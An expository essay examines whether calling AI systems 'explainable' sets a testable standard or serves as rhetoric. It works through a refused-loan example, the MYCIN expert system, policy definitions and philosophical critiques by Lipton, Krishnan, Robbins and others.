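# Explainability in AI: substantive criterion or rhetoric?

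## What does it mean to call an AI system explainable?

In the broadest sense, an AI system is explainable if people can understand how it works or why it produced a particular output. Research with this aim is called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI. Interest in it centres on systems that help make decisions about people, for instance in lending, medical diagnosis, policing and criminal sentencing. Public bodies, campaign groups and companies have all called for AI to be explainable, in varying terms. *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) lists Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum among them, and argues that they attach the requirement to the wrong thing.

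### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

Most current AI systems are built around a trained model. Developers choose a general mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on past cases until the outputs fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. The developers do not write out the rules by which the model works. A bank, for example, may have records of earlier borrowers' age, income and savings, and of whether they repaid. Training on these records produces a function that takes a new applicant's details and returns a score, such as the probability of repayment. The bank then lends to applicants whose scores reach a threshold it has set. This kind of training favours accurate scores, but it does not ensure that anyone can follow how an applicant's details led to a given score.

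Often nobody outside a bank can follow how its model gets from input to output, and sometimes nobody inside the bank can either. Such a model is opaque. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) adopt the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's distinction between two sources of opacity. A company may keep its model secret, although its own engineers understand it well, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow, as with a deep neural network. Disclosure removes secrecy but does little about complexity, so a bank that published every number inside a large neural network would leave its applicants about as well informed as before.

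Complexity is also a matter of degree. A decision tree is a model that sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's balance exceeds $10,000 and, if so, whether their income exceeds $40,000. Anyone who can read the diagram can trace a decision through a shallow tree. Sokol and Flach point out that as the tree grows, many readers lose the ability to reason about it, even though every branch is still visible. Even a small tree can mislead readers. Sokol and Flach cite work by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training assumed that the question at the top of the tree was the most important, which is not necessarily true.

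Developers can make a system explainable in two broad ways. They can build an inherently interpretable model, one simple enough for people to read directly, such as a small decision tree or a short scorecard that adds up points for income and savings. Or they can keep an opaque model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Many post-hoc methods only need to feed inputs into the model and observe the outputs, so developers can apply them to almost any model, including one they did not build. Sokol and Flach see the attraction of this flexibility but warn that it can lead to explanations of low faithfulness, which do not accurately describe how the model produces its output. An interpretable model avoids this risk because people can read the model that makes the decision.

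### A refused loan

Two types of post-hoc explanation recur in the debate, and an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both. A 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account applies for a loan. The bank's model considers only age, income and balance, and the bank rejects her application based on the model's output.

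A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in the output. Here it might assign a large negative number to the balance, a small positive one to the income and something close to zero to the age. The best-known method of this type is SHAP, which researchers and companies use widely because it is easy to run and works with any model. The applicant would learn from the attribution which of her details weighed against her and roughly how much, but not what to do about it.

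A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the input that would have changed the decision. A method finds one by searching for a case close to the applicant's for which the model gives the opposite result. Here the bank tells the applicant that her balance is too low and suggests that she raise it to $14,000 before she applies again. The bank is offering her recourse, a way to get a better decision by changing her own circumstances, from a system that everyone takes to be correct. She would need different information for contestation, which means challenging the decision as mistaken to have it reversed.

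Although the advice looks clear enough to act on, the applicant has to assume several things that the bank has not told her. Günther and colleagues imagine that she plans to increase her income to $55,000 and save the additional $5,000 a year, so that she will have the missing $10,000 at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would do as well as exactly $14,000, that a higher income cannot hurt, and that the target will still apply when she is two years older. She may even suppose that similar applicants would receive similar advice.

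The applicant may well be right on all counts if the model is simple, but she may be wrong on every count if it is complex. Günther and colleagues give an example using a random forest, a common type of model that combines many decision trees. The recommended change involves working hours, but a person who increases them beyond the recommended point would be refused again. The counterfactual is formally correct, because the model does approve the exact case it describes, but it does not support the conclusions that a sensible reader would draw. The applicant also cannot tell from the explanation which type of model the bank uses, so the researchers want providers to state such limits on a card attached to the explanation.

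### How the demand arose

People wanted programs to explain themselves long before today's AI models renewed that wish. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists) that advised physicians on infections and the choice of antibiotics. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues that revises a 1977 paper, gives one of MYCIN's rules: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of laboratory staining) and is a coccus (round), there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*.

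MYCIN's explanation facility started as a tool for programmers. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in programming code, to help him find errors. The group then realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. In later versions, when MYCIN asked, for example, whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that made the answer relevant and the facts already established. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served. HOW traced an established fact back to the rules behind it, or to something the physician had entered earlier.

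Unlike post-hoc explanations of opaque models, MYCIN's explanations gave the physician a translation of the rule that the program was actually applying. But the rules did not contain the medical knowledge that made them sound, so a student could see that the program had drawn a conclusion from certain findings without learning why the findings supported it. MYCIN could show the cause of its output but often not a justification, the reasons why a decision is right or permitted.

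The project's members later gave five overlapping reasons for wanting such explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. A survey of 200 physicians had confirmed to them that good explanations were the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation program. They did not think persuasion conflicted with understanding. They expected that users who saw how the system reached its conclusions in test cases, and found the process reasonable, would be more likely to trust it in new ones. The two aims are compatible as long as users judge the program by its real rules. But when a separate method produces the explanation, it can persuade users without accurately describing the model.

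Expert systems proved too brittle for many real problems, and models trained on data gradually replaced them. Kim (2023), in *Unexplainable Explainable AI*, dates the first use of "explainable" in AI to 1975, in the phrase "explainable decision-making system". Kim argues that the word used to express a strength of the technology but has become a slogan about what AI ought to be, applied to systems that are not explainable.

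The change is visible in the research programme that made the term XAI widely known, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched in May 2017. Eleven teams developed explainable systems, and another studied the psychology of explanation. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha 2019) defines explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. The agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to focus on the human user and the psychology of explanation. The intended users, such as intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles, were to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their systems.

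The word "appropriately" leaves room for an explanation that makes a user doubt the system when doubt is warranted. The programme also planned to measure success by comparing people who worked with and without explanations on how well they understood the system, how well they performed their tasks, and how satisfied they were. Gunning and Aha accepted that the most accurate models tend to be the least explainable, and illustrated this with a notional graph. Sokol and Flach, again following Rudin, dispute that accuracy and explainability are inherently incompatible. If they are right, a bank that defends an opaque model on grounds of accuracy would have to show that a readable model performs worse on the bank's own data.

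The demand for explainability entered AI ethics at about the same time. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six sets of AI principles, containing 47 principles, with the four principles commonly used in bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It concluded that AI needed a fifth, explicability, which combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). The source documents had used other words for the idea, including "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". *AI4People* also recommended that individuals be able to get a factual, direct and clear explanation of socially significant decisions. Floridi and colleagues valued explicability partly as a way to build public trust.

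In its ethics guidelines of April 2019, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI named four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2019, *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination*). In the passage on explicability, reproduced in the online guide *Explicability*, the group first called it crucial for users' trust. It then gave a more demanding reason, that people cannot properly contest a decision without the relevant information. But the group conceded that it is not always possible to explain a particular output. For such "black box" cases it proposed other measures, such as traceability and auditability, so a system may satisfy the principle even if nobody can explain its individual decisions.

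### Competing definitions

By this stage there was broad agreement that AI systems should be explainable, but very little agreement on the vocabulary. Sokol and Flach list seventeen terms that researchers often use interchangeably, from "explainability" and "interpretability" to "simulatability" and "sensemaking". Some definitions are circular, explaining one of these terms by another. Sokol and Flach define explainability as insights that lead to understanding, so a very large decision tree could be transparent without being explainable. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that supply their own explanations and objects to applying the word to post-hoc approximations.

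Official documents also use the term inconsistently. According to PANELFIT, a European project on research ethics and data protection, the EU guidelines treat explainability as part of transparency, alongside traceability and communication. They define it as the ability to explain both how the system works technically and the related human decisions, such as where to use it. Yet the same guidelines describe explicability as requiring transparent processes and, where possible, explainable decisions, so explainability, explicability and transparency overlap. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology separates explainability from transparency. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework now under revision, lists "explainable and interpretable" as one characteristic of trustworthy AI and "accountable and transparent" as another. Britain's Alan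 Turing Institute divides transparency into interpretability and the justifiability of the system's design and outcome.

These differences would affect how one classifies a system. Suppose the bank documents its training data and design in full but cannot say why it refused the 32-year-old. Its system could plausibly qualify as transparent on NIST's list but not as explainable. By the Turing Institute's account, it would fall short of transparency too. The more recent ISO (2025) does not settle the matter, because it describes methods for achieving the "explainability objectives" of stakeholders, from policymakers to end users, and what counts as explainable then depends largely on who sets those objectives.

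IBM's *What is explainable AI?* defines the subject as processes and methods that allow users "to comprehend and trust" the output of machine learning. This definition omits DARPA's qualification that trust be appropriate, and it makes users' trust part of what "explainable" means. Taken literally, it would exclude an explanation that gave users good reason to distrust a result.

This report uses four terms in fixed senses. A system is "explainable" if someone can give the intended audience an account of how it works or why it produced an output, whether by reading the model or by using a post-hoc method. "Interpretable" applies only to models that people can read directly. "Transparent" refers to disclosure, for instance about training data or design. As Robbins notes, a company can disclose such information without being able to explain any particular decision. "Explicability" refers to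 the ethical principle of that name in Floridi and colleagues and in the EU guidelines.

Defining the terms does not show that calling a system explainable commits anyone to much. Two banks could send the 32-year-old the same letter. At the first, any balance of $14,000 or more will get her the loan, this year or in two years. At the second, the model would approve her at exactly $14,000 today but refuse her at $15,000, or at the age of 34. Both letters are correct, and both banks advertise their systems as explainable. The word is a substantive criterion if it sets a standard that some systems can be shown by evidence to fail, and rhetoric if it works by persuading an audience, whether or not it informs them. The question is whether the second bank's model, or what the applicant can learn from its letter, could show that the bank should not call its system explainable, or whether the word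 mainly serves to reassure her.

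## What would make explainability a criterion and not just rhetoric?

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how a word can keep its appeal while its meaning changes. He called this a persuasive definition in a 1938 article, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in its entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*. A familiar word such as "culture" has a descriptive meaning, which is usually vague, and a strong emotive meaning, in this case approval. A persuasive definition makes the descriptive meaning more precise without changing the emotive one. People who accept the definition then transfer their approval to whatever the word now covers.

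*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, from ICAR, a language research laboratory in France, retells Stevenson's example of a conversation about a mutual friend. One speaker lists the friend's shortcomings in education, conversation and literary reference, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other praises the friend's imagination, sensitivity and originality, and says that he has deeper culture than many better-educated people. The second speaker has redefined "culture" "within the boundaries of its customary vagueness" so that it fits someone he already wanted to defend.

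"Explainable" can also be used as rhetoric, because it sounds better than "opaque" and few people would argue for the opposite. A physician using an expert system like MYCIN could ask for an explanation and read the rule the program was applying. A company can now call a large neural network explainable because it comes with a chart of feature attributions, and IBM's definition allows this if the chart helps users comprehend and trust the output. The word conveys the same approval in both cases, although the chart may not describe what the network does.

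A persuasive definition is not necessarily bad. ICAR objects that Stevenson finds persuasion only in the second speaker, although the first also picks one meaning of a vague word and uses it to exclude the friend. One could say the same of Rudin, who reserves "interpretable" for the kind of model she recommends. According to ICAR, a definition becomes misleading when someone constructs it to cover a particular case. A bank avoids this charge if it decides what "explainable" requires before it looks at its own model.

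### A working test

Stevenson's account shows how the word could mislead, but not how to tell whether it does so in a given case. The following four conditions are a working test for that purpose, not an established standard. Explainability is a criterion if:

1. some systems fail it;
2. evidence other than the audience's satisfaction can show that they fail;
3. it demands something that accuracy, safety and fairness do not;
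4. failure has a consequence for whoever builds or uses the system.

Without a rule on the word's use, both banks in the loan example can advertise their systems as explainable. Suppose a regulator allows this only if, for a stated period, applicants who do at least as well as the bank's letter recommends then get the loan. The first bank passes because it approves any balance of $14,000 or more, but the second fails because its model would refuse the same applicant at $15,000. An auditor can show this by running the model on that balance, and the applicant's satisfaction with her letter doesn't affect the result. The rule also demands something beyond accuracy and equal treatment of men and women, since the second model may match the first on both. If the second bank must then change its letters or stop calling its system explainable, the rule meets all four conditions.

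The evidence condition most directly separates a criterion from rhetoric. Successful rhetoric also satisfies its audience, so satisfaction cannot show that an explanation did more than persuade. Experiments can measure what people learned from an explanation separately from how much they liked it.

### Too many meanings

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, doubted that researchers had a settled standard that a model could fail. They regularly called models interpretable without defining the term. Lipton argued that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about it had a "quasi-scientific character". The literature pointed to the second. Researchers wanted interpretability in order to trust models, generate hypotheses about causes, judge whether a model would work in new settings, inform human decision-makers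 and check for fairness. A model can serve one of these aims and fail another.

Lipton also questioned whether interpretability adds anything to accuracy. If trusting a model means being confident that it performs well, sufficient accuracy already justifies that trust. If it means feeling at ease with a model one understands, the understanding may serve no obvious purpose. He also pointed out that although new EU rules seemed to entitle people to an explanation, it was unclear how anyone could prove one correct and "not merely appeasing".

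Much of the reply comes from Lipton's own paper. Accuracy scores only compare a model's predictions with the true outcomes, and he cites a case from Caruana and colleagues where that was not enough. Their model rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because asthma patients had received more aggressive treatment, so more records from the same hospitals would probably have confirmed it. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given those patients less of the care that was keeping them alive. Someone who could see how the model used asthma could have spotted the danger in advance.

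Lipton also divided the vague word into narrower ones. A model is "simulatable" if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's numbers in reasonable time. It is "decomposable" if each input, number and step has an intuitive meaning. "Algorithmic transparency" concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it will reach a unique solution. Models can fail any of these standards, and different models fail different ones. People understand well how to train a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, but nobody could simulate one with enough inputs, and Lipton thought a compact neural network might then be more transparent. "Reasonable time" is subjective, but he expected the limits of human cognition to keep disagreement about it within several orders of magnitude.

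Lipton's argument therefore counts against calling a system "explainable" without qualification, but not against naming one of these standards and specifying to whom the system is explainable, about what and for what purpose. He suggested that explanations of contestable decisions should rest on falsifiable propositions, and that there should be a way to change the decision if those propositions turn out to be false.

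### A means to other ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further than Lipton. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she challenged the widespread agreement that machine learning has a "black box problem" and that the problem is important. According to Pedeferri's 2021 summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan begins with a complaint similar to Lipton's. Saying that an interpretable system is an understandable one does not clarify what it means to understand an algorithm, or whether people should understand the prediction, the inner workings or the reasons that justify the result.

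She then separates causes from justification. If a person were asked why they gave a certain answer and described how their neurons were firing, the description might be accurate, but it would not give the reasons for the answer. Similarly, the path from input to output in a neural network does not map neatly onto considerations that would justify the output. This is a problem for the condition about evidence, because an auditor might establish that an explanation is faithful to the model while the refused applicant still cannot judge whether the refusal was right.

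Krishnan's last step bears on whether explainability imposes any requirement of its own. People usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as non-discrimination, and there may be other ways to get it. Those who treat the lack of interpretability as the problem mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook the others. In the asthma case, the hospital needed a model that was safe to use, and reading the model was one way to find out that it wasn't.

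Her argument is strong wherever another method works as well as explanation. A regulator worried about discrimination can compare approval rates for men and women with similar finances without explaining the model. But an applicant who suspects that the bank recorded her income wrongly needs to know which figures it used and whether the correct one would have changed the result, and she can't learn that from statistics about other applicants. A requirement can also be a means to an end and still be substantive. For example, a seat belt is only a means of surviving a crash, but an inspector can fail a car for not having one.

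In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote reasons from purposes in this way about medicine. He considers an opaque medical model problematic to the extent that its opacity may undermine two purposes: ensuring that the model generalises to new cases, and getting good decisions from clinicians and machines together. One can then ask whether post-hoc explanations serve each purpose better than proven reliability or a model that is interpretable by design. Krishnan leaves room for this approach, writing that her paper does not make "a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

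### The catch in Robbins's argument

Robbins takes the purpose of a principle of explicability to be "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. By this he means that a person can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's decision. He then raises three misgivings about the principle.

Robbins argues that companies and public bodies attach the requirement to the wrong thing, and he supports this with a comparison to his daughter. When she hits her brother, he demands an explanation, but when she suddenly starts to dance, he does not. It would be odd to require that children in general be "explicable", because it is the harmful act that creates the need for an explanation. Some guidelines limit the principle to decisions that significantly affect people. Robbins thinks this concedes his point, because it separates decisions that need explaining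 from those that do not, a distinction that has nothing to do with AI.

Robbins also objects that many uses of AI carry little risk. One program listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It is right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds faster. He would judge it on accuracy alone, because a caller whose cardiac arrest it misses is no worse off than if the program did not exist. A footnote in his paper casts some doubt on this, since operators might come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the program reports one.

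These two objections narrow the range of systems that could fail the standard, but the standard still applies to a refused loan, which Robbins agrees requires an explanation. His third objection, the catch, applies to such cases. An explanation gives a loan officer control only if the officer can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. For example, the officer should overturn a refusal based on the applicant's height, and may uphold one based on debts and savings. But if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning. Robbins concludes that machine learning should not make any decision that requires an explanation.

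This conclusion would exclude opaque models from lending altogether, which is a severe consequence, so it hardly treats explainability as empty. But it makes it harder to meet the condition that explainability require something of its own, because a list of approved considerations would be enough by itself and explanations of a learned model would add nothing.

The weak step in Robbins's argument is the inference that if we know which considerations are acceptable, we don't need machine learning. A bank may be certain that income, debts and savings are legitimate considerations but have no idea how much weight to give each in predicting repayment. It can use machine learning to estimate those weights from its records. Robbins contrasts hand-written rules with deep learning, and so overlooks models that are both learned and readable. Lipton cites the American credit-scoring company FICO, which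 reported in 2011 that it trained its models by logistic regression, a simple statistical method, partly for interpretability. A loan officer can also recognise an unacceptable consideration without having a complete list of acceptable ones.

### A fifth principle or a prima facie duty

A narrower dispute concerns the principle of explicability that Floridi and colleagues added to the four principles of bioethics. In a 2022 paper on radiology, Ursin, Timmermann and Steger questioned whether a fifth principle was conceptually necessary. Critics argue that explicability only enables people to apply the other four, so it is subordinate to them and cannot be a principle of the same kind. Some accept that AI has made explainability a new ethical concern, but regard it as knowledge people need before they can apply the principles, or as a demand that follows from them. Respect for autonomy, for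 example, already obliges a doctor to tell a patient what she needs to know before she consents.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* replies that being subordinate does not disqualify explicability as a principle. The four principles in the original theory themselves sit between general moral norms and the particular requirements of medicine, and explicability can likewise connect ethical theory with technical demands on AI. The paper also has to explain why the principle would not apply equally to doctors, whose brains are opaque too. It answers that people's social environments can explain their decisions in a way that does not work for AI. This argument seems weaker, because a doctor's training and workplace only partly explain a particular diagnosis.

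Whether explicability counts as a principle matters little for the working test. If respect for autonomy requires an explanation, a hospital that cannot give one has failed to do something it ought to do, even if its system is accurate, safe and fair.

In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) proposes a prima facie duty, one that holds unless good reasons override it, to make machine learning algorithms explicable in morally significant situations. He has in mind uses that assess people's capacities, characters or properties in ways that affect their lives, such as sentencing and job interviews. The duty falls on developers, the organisations that commission a system and the regulators that supervise it.

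In answering the critics, Cheon grants that opacity is not always objectionable, since nobody needs to explain how a pill works if it has proved safe and effective and people know when to take it. He objects to opacity when it leaves people unable to tell whether their trust is warranted, or deprives decision-makers of control. He accuses Robbins of assuming without argument that control is the only purpose of explanation. Robbins thinks an explanation should go to the person who uses the algorithm, because an applicant would not know whether a given ratio of debt to income justified a refusal. Cheon replies that the applicant may still need an explanation, even if it is not enough for her to judge the decision. He also holds that the moral obligation to explain does not include raising people's trust, whatever the commercial value of doing so. This agrees with the condition that satisfaction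 is not evidence.

The exceptions are broad, however. Cheon allows accuracy to outweigh explicability in medical diagnosis, speed to outweigh it in emergencies, and privacy or fairness to outweigh it in hiring. He says the legitimacy of each trade-off depends on whether the people affected accept or consent to it, but does not describe how a hospital would obtain their agreement. In one passage he says superior accuracy can justify an inscrutable diagnostic model, but in another he says a doctor who relies on an accurate but unexplained diagnosis of skin cancer lacks control, and asks how she can be responsible to her patients. A prima facie duty can accommodate both, but a hospital could not use it to decide whether to adopt the model. Cheon gives good reasons to want a standard, and the burden of justification falls on whoever sets it aside. But he leaves the question of what kinds of explanation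 different contexts require to separate work, so he does not yet specify what a system must provide to meet the standard.

### How policymakers and researchers use the word

The philosophical replies show that explainability could be a criterion. Whether people use it as one is an empirical question, and two reviews provide relevant evidence. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) examines government communications, reports, regulations and technical standards from the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, from 2018 onwards. Its list of policy documents is not exhaustive and contains 32 items, not counting the standards. The paper identifies common themes and then compares the documents with research on explanation methods and their users.

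Nannini and colleagues found that policies often relied on coarse notions of explanation. Many documents called for explainability without saying who should receive an explanation, for what purpose or of what kind. Even "end-users" was ambiguous, since it could mean users of the system or users of the explanation. More detailed work did not always make it into policy. NIST published two papers on explainability in 2021, one of which drew on psychology to distinguish the needs of different audiences, but the reviewers found only a coarse overview of the terms in its 2023 risk management framework. The British data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute had produced much fuller guidance in 2020, with separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and management, but the reviewers found no binding British standard to back it up.

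The review connects this vagueness with a risk of "ethics-washing", in which an organisation claims to follow ethical principles without putting them into practice. Where a policy leaves the choice to providers, an uninterested provider can pick the easiest method, draw attention to the parts of a system that look good, and leave a refused applicant without advice on what to do. Since the reviewers studied documents and not companies' conduct, their findings show that the word leaves room for such behaviour but not how often it occurs. Many of the texts, including the EU's AI Act, were still drafts in early 2023. A working group at the engineering association IEEE was also still drafting mandatory requirements for recognising a system as explainable, which would have addressed the first condition directly.

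The second review covers researchers. For *Mapping the landscape of ethical considerations in explainable AI research*, Nannini, Marchiori Manerba and Beretta (2024) searched the Scopus database for papers that combined terms from explainable AI with terms from ethics, and found 410. Screening left 237, and a full reading removed another 160 that were surveys or did not deal with the two subjects together. The reviewers sorted the remaining 77 by how seriously each paper engaged with ethics.

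| Treatment of ethics | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions ethics in passing | 29 | 38% |
| Discusses ethical principles without systematic analysis | 21 | 27% |
| Analyses ethical questions without linking them to the design of a tool | 12 | 16% |
| Proposes a tool informed by ethics, but does not fully support the link | 9 | 12% |
| Integrates ethical analysis into the design of a tool | 6 | 8% |

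Nearly two-thirds of the papers fall into the top two rows. These papers typically mentioned ethics in the abstract or introduction as a reason for the work but did not connect it to the method they proposed. In contrast, one of the six papers in the bottom row used the four bioethical principles to assess explainability in clinical decision support systems. A separate mapping study, *The Role of Explainable AI in the Research Field of AI Ethics*, started from the premise that the two fields lack a common framework.

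In the papers in the top row, ethics lends importance to a method without constraining it, much as Stevenson's speaker borrows the prestige of "culture". But the figures do not show that the methods are poor, because a paper might mention ethics in one sentence and then rigorously test whether its explanations are faithful. The percentages also do not describe explainable AI research as a whole, because the search only looked for papers that used ethical vocabulary. Better technical methods may not be enough. Nannini and Huyskes (2025) warn in *Nullius in explanans* that purely algorithmic solutions can overlook social and organisational risks that could make explanations less factual or informative.

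### Whether rhetoric and criterion exclude each other

So far "rhetoric" has been a term of suspicion. Reijers (2026), in *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, accepts that explainable AI is rhetorical but denies that this makes it undesirable. He draws on Plato's charge against rhetoric and Aristotle's response, and treats rhetoric as both a poison and a cure for political life. Greek citizens needed it in court, at public events and in the assembly. Explanations of AI decisions may play a similar role, provided they cultivate the civic virtues appropriate to their setting. Reijers discusses predictive policing, credit scoring and prediction markets, and warns that explainable AI can also lead to domination, conformism and political recalcitrance.

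Reijers, Matzner and colleagues (2024) describe the settings in more detail in an earlier version of the argument, *AI Explainability, Temporality, and Civic Virtue*, which uses Aristotle's division of rhetoric by time. Forensic speech explains what has happened, epideictic speech explains why someone deserves praise or blame now, and deliberative speech explains why people should or should not support some future outcome. A credit score builds a reputation out of past events, so its explanations are forensic and have to meet requirements of historical proof. An AI system that helps citizens deliberate online would need deliberative explanations, which Reijers and colleagues think should meet more stringent requirements.

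Aristotle's courtroom suggests that rhetoric and criterion are compatible. A prosecutor tries to persuade the jury but must also follow the court's rules of evidence. A prosecutor who wins a conviction with a forged document has persuaded the jury but broken those rules. Similarly, a bank may write its letter to win the applicant's acceptance, and an auditor may still check the letter against the model. Rhetoric and criterion are incompatible only when persuasion is the sole measure of success, as it would be if a bank judged its explanations entirely by how satisfied applicants were.

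Civic virtue is hard to apply as a standard to a single system, though. Conformism among borrowers has many causes, so it would be hard to trace a change in it to one bank's explanations. Historical proof is easier to apply. The second bank could prove that its letter describes the applicant's finances correctly by producing the statement that shows $4,000 in her account. But that proof concerns the past, and she also needs to know how the model will treat her when she comes back with $15,000.

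## Explainable to whom, about what, and for what purpose?

The second bank has explained why its system refused the applicant, but not how the system would treat her if she had a higher balance. "This system is explainable" is therefore incomplete, much like "this town is close", which nobody can judge without knowing what the town is close to.

A useful definition of explainability comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that establishes what a system must do and how well. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021), in *Exploring Explainability*, reviewed 229 papers from several disciplines and discussed the definitions they found with six philosophers and psychologists. The definitions differed on what to explain, to whom, and in what circumstances. Chazette and colleagues turned these differences into variables instead of choosing among the definitions. On their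 definition, a system is explainable in a given aspect, to a given addressee and in a given context, if and only if some explainer can give the addressee information that enables them to understand that aspect.

The definition builds on work that Köhl and colleagues published in 2019. Bohlender and Köhl (2019), in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*, use a car's navigation system to show why the addressee matters. The route leaves the motorway and rejoins it at the next junction, and the driver wonders why. The system has received a message about an accident on the stretch in between. An engineer could find this in the log of traffic messages, but the average driver could not. An accident symbol on the map would be enough for the driver. A spoken announcement would also work, unless the driver is deaf.

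The context includes the time available and what is at stake. A driver at speed can take in a symbol but not three paragraphs, while a loan applicant can reread a letter at home. A system can explain itself, as MYCIN did by displaying its own rules, but Bohlender and Köhl also count manuals and human experts as explainers. A bank could therefore make an opaque model explainable in some respects by employing people who can answer questions about it.

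Bohlender and Köhl admit that their definition doesn't cover whether anyone provides the explanation when asked. A bank would satisfy it even if the one engineer who understood the model never replied to applicants. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (*In Terms of Explainability*, 2026) compare four definitions of this family and find that none explicitly requires the information to be correct. They propose that an explanation should consist of provably correct information that measurably contributes to the addressee's understanding, with a stated goal. Requiring correctness is an improvement, although whether anyone can establish it for a learned model is a separate question. But "contributes" is weaker than "enables". A letter stating only that the model considers age, income and balance would contribute to an applicant's understanding of the bank's decision without telling her why it refused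 her.

### What there is to explain

Chazette and colleagues list aspects from the literature that a system's provider might explain, including the system's inner logic, its performance and its knowledge about the user. They do not prescribe which ones the provider should explain. *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) also mentions why a system uses personal data and how to operate the system. Five aspects are especially relevant to the loan model.

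| Aspect | Question about the loan model | What an answer would contain |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision | Why did the model refuse this applicant? | The details that led to her refusal |
| General behaviour | How do decisions change as balances rise? | A pattern that holds across many applicants |
| Internal mechanism | Which calculations produce the score? | The model's branches or weights, and what they do |
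| Training and purpose | What did the bank train the model to predict, and from which records? | The source of the data and the chosen target |
| Justification of its use | Why should this model decide who gets a loan? | Reasons why its use is lawful, fair and better than the alternatives |

Unlike the other rows, which concern how the model works or came about, the last row concerns justification. Speith (2023) similarly separates scientific explanations from explanations by reasons in *Building Bridges for Better Machines*. Krishnan's distinction between causes and justification also applies in reverse, since a good justification for using the model does not explain what caused a particular refusal.

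The philosopher Alex John London has argued that opaque models are not so different from ordinary medical practice, since clinicians prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that doctors could still justify prescribing a treatment without knowing its mechanism, because it had worked for patients with similar symptoms, ideally in randomised trials. Buijsman adds that a diagnostic model resembles the doctor's decision more than it resembles the pill, and people expect reasons for decisions. London's comparison therefore supports using a well-tested model whose mechanism nobody understands, but it does not show that a doctor or a bank may decide an individual case without giving reasons.

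The term "internal mechanism" also covers several things. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, using the word to mean knowledge of a system rather than disclosure. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data.

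Creel argues that each kind of transparency can exist without the others, and her examples support this. Cosmologists used two software packages to compute the same mathematical function and discovered coding errors by comparing the results. They knew the algorithm but had misjudged what the code did. Someone can trace an image through every unit of a small neural network and predict the output without knowing what rule the network uses to classify images. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can change individual bits in the electronics, which nobody could discover by reading the program.

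The same distinction applies to a bank. If a clerk typed the applicant's income as $5,000 instead of $50,000, even a perfect account of the algorithm and code would not reveal the mistake. The applicant would need to see the data the bank used in her case, which is some of the easiest information for the bank to provide.

### Who asks which question

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) connects these aspects with the people who need to know about them. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything relevant to explaining it. A model can therefore be opaque to an applicant but not to its developer. Which facts are relevant depends on what each person has to do.

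Zednik's example is a system that assesses loan risk. He adopts a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues and matches the roles with questions about what the system does, why, how and where. The questions come from the neuroscientist David Marr's account of explanation in cognitive science.

- A teller who enters data asks what the system does, for instance which date format it accepts and which output to pass on.
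- A back-office employee who decides on the loan asks why, and has to know that a score of 0.794 indicates a high risk.
- The applicant also asks why, as does an examiner who suspects that the system associates a foreign birthplace with risk.
- Developers ask how the system computes its output, so that they can change it, and sometimes where in the hardware a process takes place.

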